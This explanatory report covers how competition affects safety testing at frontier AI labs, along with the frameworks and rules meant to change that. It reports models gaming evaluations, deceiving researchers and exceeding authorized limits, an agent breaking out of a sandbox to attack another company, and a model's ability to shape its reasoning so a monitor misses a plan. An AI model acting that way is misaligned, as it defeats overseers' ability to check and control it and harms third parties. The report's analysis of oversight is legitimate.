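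Developers now test models on a scale that human reviewers could not match. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks taken from the company's own work. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need 9,000 hours, or more than four working years. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

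Automated testing helps most with dangers people have already thought of. According to Windows Central, a person familiar with GPT-4's testing said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in. If the testers needed those two months to work out what to look for, faster computers would not have saved much time.

### The *Financial Times* report

On 11 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the work, who also described fewer resources and less thorough tests. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, one person who was testing the forthcoming o3 model called the approach "reckless". OpenAI released o3 five days after the *Financial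 Times* report.

The report also gave evidence that the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous its models could become if someone fine-tuned them (trained them further) for a harmful purpose. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company had done so only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini mentioned a biological task that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve but gave no such result for newer models.

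Another complaint was that OpenAI often tested checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuning, and said that it followed best practice and documented its methods.

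The contrast between six months and a few days exaggerates the change. OpenAI had to invent many of its tests for GPT-4 and could reuse them for o3. It also announced o3 in December 2024 and invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access, so some people could have examined a version months before the launch. But the version OpenAI released in April was different, so early tests were only partly informative.

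OpenAI's answer that it automated testing convincingly explains why a test takes days instead of months. The answer is weak on the depth of testing, because automation can't explain why the company left its newest models out of a test it had promised to do.

### Outside testing of major releases

Outside testers provide a check on what a company reports about its own models. The most prominent are METR, the government-run UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and Apollo Research, which looks for deception. The table combines their accounts with the developers' safety reports.

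| Model | Release | Outside testers and their access | Limits or problems | Developer's safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 February 2025 | METR, an earlier version, one week | Little time, and not the final version | Release day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, as an experimental model | n/a | Three weeks without a safety report | 16 April 2025 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | METR, an earlier version, about three weeks | METR described the testing time as short | Release day |
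| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025 | Apollo, an early version | Apollo advised against releasing that version | Release day |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | METR, length n/a | OpenAI reviewed METR's text | Release day |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo and others, length n/a | n/a | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | Apollo, early versions, 12 days at most | Apollo gave no formal assessment | Release day |
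| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 26 June 2026, limited preview | METR, the final version, length n/a | Cheating upset the main measurement | Release day |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | UK AISI and Apollo, length n/a | Malicious actions in up to 12% of some simulated runs | Release day, with later corrections |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | METR, length n/a | n/a | n/a |

These cases don't show a steady decline in access time. METR had one week with GPT-4.5, according to a copy of its report at Longterm Wiki, and about three weeks with o3, the model in the *Financial Times* story. So although some testers had only days with o3, not all did.

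METR's access had improved in other ways by June 2026. It received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's unedited reasoning, and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). The last two matter because a model's reasoning can reveal a plan that doesn't appear in its answer, and because safeguards can mask a dangerous ability.

METR could not get a reliable estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, because the model's score depended heavily on which runs METR counted as cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. A few weeks later, in July, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of two models involved when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testing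 had shown that the model tended to exploit weaknesses in software, but nobody used that warning to predict what it would do next.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested, which makes a short test much less informative. Anthropic first gave Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. Apollo saw no flagrant misconduct, but the model said so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without many more experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. A longer testing period might have produced one, but automation alone would not have helped, because the tests needed redesigning.

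Testing an early version can be useful if the company acts on what testers find. Apollo found so much deception in an early Claude Opus 4 that it advised Anthropic not to release that version or use it internally. Anthropic trained the model further and reported the episode in its system card. Testing only the final version would have left less time to fix the problem. Testing both versions is probably best, since otherwise nobody outside the company knows whether the fix worked.

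Outside testers don't always control what they publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* notes a similar legal review a year earlier. METR disclosed the condition both times. Outside results can also arrive too late to affect a release. AI Tech Connect reports that the UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models in 270 scenarios to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The paper appeared in April 2026, more than four months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

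### When safety reports come out

Most of the safety reports in the table came out on release day. The exception is Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out 22 days after the model's release. Both this delay and OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025 depended on how the company classified its own model. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although the public could already use it, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

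A report published on time may still be unfinished. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* highlighted a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

Six days later, OpenAI expanded the system card to explain which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and how its honeypot test, which tempts a model to misbehave, related to the training and to the Hugging Face attack. This information matters for interpreting a perfect score, because a model that has practised on similar cases can pass a test without having become more trustworthy in general. OpenAI added that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable elsewhere. On 22 September it corrected some health scores that a misconfigured test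 had distorted.

OpenAI dated the corrections and described what had changed, which is a good sign. But customers had already been using the model for up to 19 days when it published them. A week's delay would have let OpenAI include the explanation of its alignment tests in the original report.

### Staff, compute and money

Much less is known about the companies' safety spending than about their safety tests. Epoch AI's estimates do not separate out safety research at any of the three companies, so the 5% in Gan's model is an assumption.

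In July 2023, OpenAI promised Superalignment, a new team working on the control of superhuman AI, 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Ten months later, the team's two leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

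Keeping the promise would soon have required only a small share of OpenAI's compute. A fifth of its data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 was about 2% of its capacity two years later, though the percentage would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. A promise of a fixed share of each year's compute would have required far more.

Data on safety staffing are also patchy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's long-term planning before he resigned, told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had left. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks. This was one former employee's count, and it left out people who worked on everyday safety, such as stopping a model from writing malware. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, by contrast, reported in August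 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024.

A safety team can grow while its share of a company's staff shrinks. If the company triples its staff while the safety team doubles, the team's share falls by a third. Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of safety effort because AI agents are doing more of the work, as they did in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models.

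OpenAI has also reorganized its safety staff. It replaced Heidecke and put safety under Mia Glaese, who leads work across research and safety, according to WIRED. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The change could give safety staff more influence, because they would see problems before a launch date was fixed, but it could also make them less independent of the people whose models they check.

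Safety costs also continue after a launch. OpenAI's monitoring system checks every use of Astra in which the model operates other software. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute cost as "significant", and that cost grows with the number of customers.

### What safety frameworks say about rivals

Each of the three companies has a safety framework, a written policy on which safeguards each dangerous ability requires. All three have published texts that let them do less on safety if their competitors do less.

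The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had no exception for rivals' releases. The company added one on 15 April 2025, four days after the *Financial Times* report. OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

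Anthropic's policy has changed more. In September 2023, the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It could imagine loosening this restriction only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe through reckless AI development. By October 2024, the exception covered ordinary competitors, and Anthropic might lower its safeguards if one passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

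In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if competitors did not. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were moving ahead so quickly. Anthropic still said it would delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. With a lead over OpenAI of at most five weeks in December 2026, it could easily conclude that it was not the leader.

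Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presents its safeguards partly as recommendations for the industry. It warns that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

These clauses have a reasonable defence. If a rival has already released a model that helps people build biological weapons, withholding a similar model prevents little further harm and may let the less careful company take the market. But this argument only works if the danger is the same whoever releases the model, so it is weaker for accidents, where a second company with poor control over its agents adds a second source of risk. The clauses also make each company's standard depend on its judgement of the others, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to judge its rivals harshly. OpenAI's requirement of a public announcement is a useful check, since it should at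 least let outsiders see when the company uses its exception.

These clauses are the most direct evidence on competition. Companies rarely admit that a rival led them to shorten a test, but here they have stated in advance that rivals' behaviour can lower their standards.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he thought both cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

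Coxon argued that the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure it operates under, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He did not accuse either company of faking that work. Researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Anthropic's staff largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed, then published a plan under which Anthropic would continue building AI (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Shortly before the resignation,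 Anthropic had said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

Coxon trained models and did not test them, so his account is better evidence of why researchers keep going than of how thoroughly the companies check their products. He also gave up money to speak out. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, so he is unlikely to have exaggerated for personal gain, although he could still be wrong about the size of the risk.

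David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches during his three and a half years there, or about one every three and a half months. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI's culture was broken and that its sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He repeated his criticism of the culture on NPR a week later.

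Robinson mainly objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face attack, and wanted AI companies to be run as rigorously as nuclear power plants.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. The reply does not address his argument, because he was criticizing the practice of improving safeguards after each failure. The best defence of iterative deployment is that developers learn from real use what no test would reveal, and that small early failures can prevent large later ones. This defence is less persuasive when a failure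 means an attack on another company's computers than it was when a failure meant an embarrassing answer from a chatbot.

Robinson complained about the pace of launches, and September 2026 is an example. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, added documentation for two smaller models on the 22nd and for a set of always-on agents on the 29th, and had another major model planned for October. Each needed its own safety assessment. Around the same time, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak of sensitive information. Nobody has reported a connection between the dismissals and Robinson's decision.

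### Releases that OpenAI delayed, restricted or cancelled

OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests raised concerns about whether the model would stay within authorized limits and report its actions accurately. The company confirmed these concerns in late September, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). The model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Cancelling the launch meant forgoing what OpenAI had expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026).

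OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with its next release, on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 would have come out in October, the delay was roughly two and a half to seven weeks, about as long as the top company's lead over the second in December. OpenAI therefore accepted a delay that could have lost it first place, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done.

OpenAI had postponed launches before. In July 2025 it delayed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests. Sam Altman said the company could not take the weights back once they were out, according to *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model on 5 August, after fine-tuning a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The *Financial Times*' sources had said in April that this kind of test was missing, so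 the few weeks of delay allowed deeper testing.

OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, saying on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass alignment tests before most of its staff can use it as a coding agent, so part of the testing takes place well before a launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards during research, internal use and public release, and counting only the days before release leaves out the first two stages.

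Astra came out 27 days after the August announcement, with its strongest cyber features limited to a small group of testers. Customers still got a model that was harder to supervise than its predecessor. In one test, OpenAI told models to follow an arbitrary rule in their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was of medium length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can control its reasoning this way can also hide a bad plan from a monitor that reads its reasoning.

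OpenAI published this finding and launched anyway, because its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely to break rules. It promised not to let monitoring weaken further beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour would carry over to new situations. More testing uncovered a serious weakness but did not stop the release, so the number of tests is a poor measure of caution unless a company also says which results would stop a release.

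OpenAI slowed down in August despite competition from Anthropic. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue at full speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. However, the pause left OpenAI free to keep working on its other models.

Anthropic has also restricted releases. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model. After models from both companies broke out of test environments that summer, the companies paused some evaluations to improve their monitoring, temporarily reducing testing for the sake of safety.

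OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). This is evidence of caution by the government more than by the company.

### How much competition explains

Automation explains much of the fall in testing time. Developers can now run in hours what once took weeks, and they reuse tests from one model to the next. But if automation were the only cause, the tests would have stayed as deep and outside testers would have had enough time to reach conclusions. OpenAI's missing fine-tuning results in early 2025 and Apollo's missing assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 both suggest that something else determined the launch dates.

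Shorter product cycles partly explain shorter safety tests. A company that releases a slightly better model every two months has less to check each time than one that releases a much better model every two years. But small changes add up, and several quick checks may miss a danger that a single long one would find. The shorter cycles are also partly a result of competition, since a company with no close rival could wait and release the improvements together.

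The evidence that competition led companies to rush safety testing comes from insiders and the companies' own policies. The *Financial Times*' sources said that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with its rivals, Coxon and Robinson described constant pressure to launch, and all three frameworks mention competitors. The timing supports this explanation less well, because OpenAI was already rushing in May 2024, when it was under less pressure than in 2026, after it had lost its clear lead. In May 2024, it sent invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had run the tests.

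The events of 2026 are the strongest evidence that more competition does not always mean less testing. The race became closer, yet OpenAI gave METR a final model, blocked internal use until a model passed its tests, and abandoned a major launch. Most of these changes followed an accident that hurt another company and embarrassed OpenAI. Companies seem to respond quickly once harm has happened and everyone can see it. Astra's launch less than four weeks after the August warning suggests that competition still limits how long they will wait.

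Competition is probably the main reason that testers get so little time before a launch, and companies can still run many tests in that time mainly because of automation. This judgement is best supported for OpenAI, which has had more leaks and published more about its delays than its rivals. The evidence on Anthropic and Google is too thin to say which of the three has cut its testing most. A dated record of how long each test took, which version it covered and who could have stopped the launch would make that comparison possible.

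## Which commitments and rules would change the incentive

At the start of December 2026, the leading developers had no common binding limit on how fast they could build stronger models. Most of them had signed voluntary pledges, and the EU and California had made some safety work compulsory. A shared limit on capability would do more to reduce the advantage of moving first, as would a compulsory wait before a new model helps build the next one. Both were still proposals, apart from a short wait that Anthropic had imposed on itself.

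A commitment or rule can make speed less rewarding, or it can require a minimum of safety work regardless of what rivals do. It works best if it covers every serious competitor and someone can detect breaches. Otherwise, a careful company falls behind one that keeps racing.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Makes speed less rewarding | Minimum of safety work | Who it covers | Detection and penalties |
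|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed 29 September, voluntary | No | Controls and audits, with no amounts | Six US companies | Outside audits, no penalties |
| Embedded evaluators | Under way | No | No | Anthropic and OpenAI | Good access, no penalties |
| Paris Call | Signed 9 November, voluntary | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Ten companies, without Google or Meta | Shared incident alerts, no penalties |
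| Shared capability limits | Proposed by OpenAI | Yes | Safeguards before each step | Companies that agree | Not specified |
| Wait before a model improves its successor | 14 days at Anthropic, 60 to 90 proposed for US law | Yes, if long enough | No | Anthropic so far | Hard to check from outside |
| White House model review | Voluntary | Slightly | Unclear | Companies that take part | Confidential terms |
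| EU AI Act | In force | No | Yes | Developers that sell in the EU | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | Whatever the company's own policy promises | Large developers | Up to $1 million per violation |

### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI in general. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the text commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

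1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

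None of this limits how fast a company can develop AI. The text also sets no minimum length for an audit and includes no result that would stop a launch, so a company could comply by running a very short test. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which leaves each to decide alone how much safety work it can do while the others race.

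Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already followed several of its practices, and that the model behind the Hugging Face attack had gotten around its isolation from the web despite existing controls.

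The board committee may be the most useful layer. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee that hears directly from safety staff and auditors would make such warnings harder to ignore. But staff and auditors would be reporting to the company's own board, so a rival couldn't use their reports to confirm that everyone is being equally careful.

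The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they acknowledged that turning the measures into law might make sense. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman has since cited the promise to set standards as a reason for the companies to discuss limits based on pretraining loss. The accord could therefore lead to a common rule, although it does not contain one.

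### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside the company, which should make it much harder to hide a breach. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

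In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, such evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track three measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. The last measurement is essential for any rule that sets a minimum share of compute for safety, because outsiders otherwise have to guess the share.

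Competition can limit openness even under this kind of access. In its first major report under such access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

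METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say which findings depended on them. That is an improvement on June, when OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. The access is similar, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine a bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish. METR's presence would matter more if the companies agreed to a limit, since Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that restraint lasts more easily when each company can quickly learn that another has sped up.

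### The Paris Call and the value of penalties

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts could help companies learn from one another's accidents. But the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

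An earlier pledge had stronger wording. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies from countries including the US, China and the United Arab Emirates promised not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. But each company set its own threshold for unacceptable risk, and less than two years later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

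Voluntary promises can work if the signatories punish those who break them. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using an evolutionary model in which developers copy whichever strategies earn the most. Developers choose whether to sign an agreement to act safely. If one signs and then cuts corners, either the other signatories or an institution penalizes it.

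With strong enough penalties, these agreements led to good outcomes for society in every kind of short race that Han and colleagues considered. Punishing all risk-taking, even by developers who had promised nothing, sometimes did harm because it also slowed projects whose benefits outweighed their risks. The agreements avoided this because developers signed them only when safety was worth the delay.

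The payoffs in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment show that a larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection, and vice versa. In the nine-round example at the highest risk level, cheating once put a player half a step ahead and raised the expected payoff from 59 points to about 99. If a cheater who gets caught moves back half a step, the race ends in a tie. That leaves the cheater with about 54 points, so the penalty deters a player who expects at least a 90% chance of being caught. If the penalty is a full step, the cheater loses the race and keeps about 10 points, so a 45% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating.

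Embarrassment is the only penalty for breaking the accord or the Paris Call. OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face attack suggest that embarrassment has some effect, but in that case it came after the harm.

### Limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this when he published the company's pretraining losses on 22 November. Developers would promise not to cross the limits until they understood what their models were doing and had better tools to monitor them, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). They would also agree on ways to test models and to check one another's safety claims.

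Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They favoured measuring progress by perplexity, which is pretraining loss on another scale.

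A limit like this would make speed less rewarding. Suppose one company reaches the limit in January, its closest rival gets there five weeks later, and neither can show adequate safeguards until July. Both then start the next step at about the same time. The leader gets five weeks of extra sales but no head start on the next model, so it has less reason to skip tests on the way. The steps would need to be small, because companies could keep buying chips and developing new methods while they waited, then leap ahead when the limit was raised.

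One clear advantage of basing limits on loss rather than compute is that loss reflects efficiency gains. A company under a compute limit can still build a much stronger model by using its chips more efficiently, and a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks such gains account for much of the recent acceleration.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness and offered to work on shared measures, but he raised three problems with using loss as a limit:

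- **It is incomplete.** Loss misses what a model learns in later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports.
- **Companies can game it.** They can change the figure by adjusting the training or the format of the test. For example, a company whose limit applied to code could leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model programming later.
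- **It could make development more dangerous.** A limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results and can teach it to cheat to get them.

An outside evaluator could solve part of the second problem by testing every company's model on the same text and keeping that text private, so that companies could not train on it. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would also keep differences in how companies divide up text from affecting the scores. Without a common text, a rule that each company stop after lowering its loss by 0.02 on its own scale would stop OpenAI in about seven weeks at its 2026 pace, and Anthropic in roughly six to eleven months.

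The other two problems require more than one measure. Kaplan favours combining measures of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also called for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than their public exchange might suggest.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post does not set the first limit or explain who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary because cautious companies otherwise fall behind. It cited its pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said the pause came "at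 a real competitive cost".

### A wait before AI improves AI

Anthropic's main proposal would slow the use of new models in AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out principles for federal legislation.

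Under one of these principles, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, so Anthropic risks losing that lead.

Leading developers can use their best models for research two to three months before rivals can buy them. A wait of 60 to 90 days would remove most of this advantage, but a 14-day wait removes only a small part.

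Enforcement would be difficult. Engineers use the same agents for research, product work and maintenance, so a company could describe an improvement to its training software as maintenance. Embedded evaluators with access to usage records could catch large violations, but the law would need to clearly define research on the next model.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the delay was announced, so investors did not seem to mind it. One morning's trading is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will always punish a company for restraint.

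### Government review and standards

The White House has its own voluntary process for examining models before release, under an executive order of 2 June 2026. It gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Its terms were still confidential on 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish them.

Even a voluntary review can affect a launch, as the limited first release of GPT-5.6 showed. If reviews took the same time for every company, they would delay every launch without changing the order, and no company would gain by refusing one. But when the terms are confidential, a company can't tell whether its rivals had to wait as long as it did.

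Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. It could help most if it set a minimum length and depth for safety tests and gave companies a reason to comply, for example if governments and large customers bought only from companies that passed. A body that only wrote guidance would add little to the meetings that the White House accord already provides for.

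### Bills before Congress

A federal law could bind every developer that operates in the US, but none of the main proposals had become law by early December. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

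Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The test of imminent catastrophe is hard to meet because evidence about a new model is usually uncertain before release. A government that had to prove its case in court could rarely stop a rushed launch, so the draft would do little to change a company's plans.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. According to Parekh, the plan Amodei published in November would set a federal minimum and let states adopt stricter rules. This matters for safety investment because a weak federal law that cancelled stronger state laws could leave companies with fewer duties than before.

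*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law. But Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

### Laws already in force

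The EU's AI Act has the strongest binding rules. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act applies to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies.

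A voluntary code that helps companies show that they comply gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. Apollo had at most 12 days with Claude Opus 4.6. A firm four-week minimum would make it harder for companies to use a rival's launch as a reason for rushing.

In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's October run rate, 3% would be about $2.4 billion, or three times the extra revenue from five weeks of 10% higher sales. The threat of a fine could therefore outweigh the commercial gain from a short lead if companies expect the Commission to impose one. However, the duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, so they do little to slow a company that uses a stronger model internally.

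California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes breaches easier to detect.

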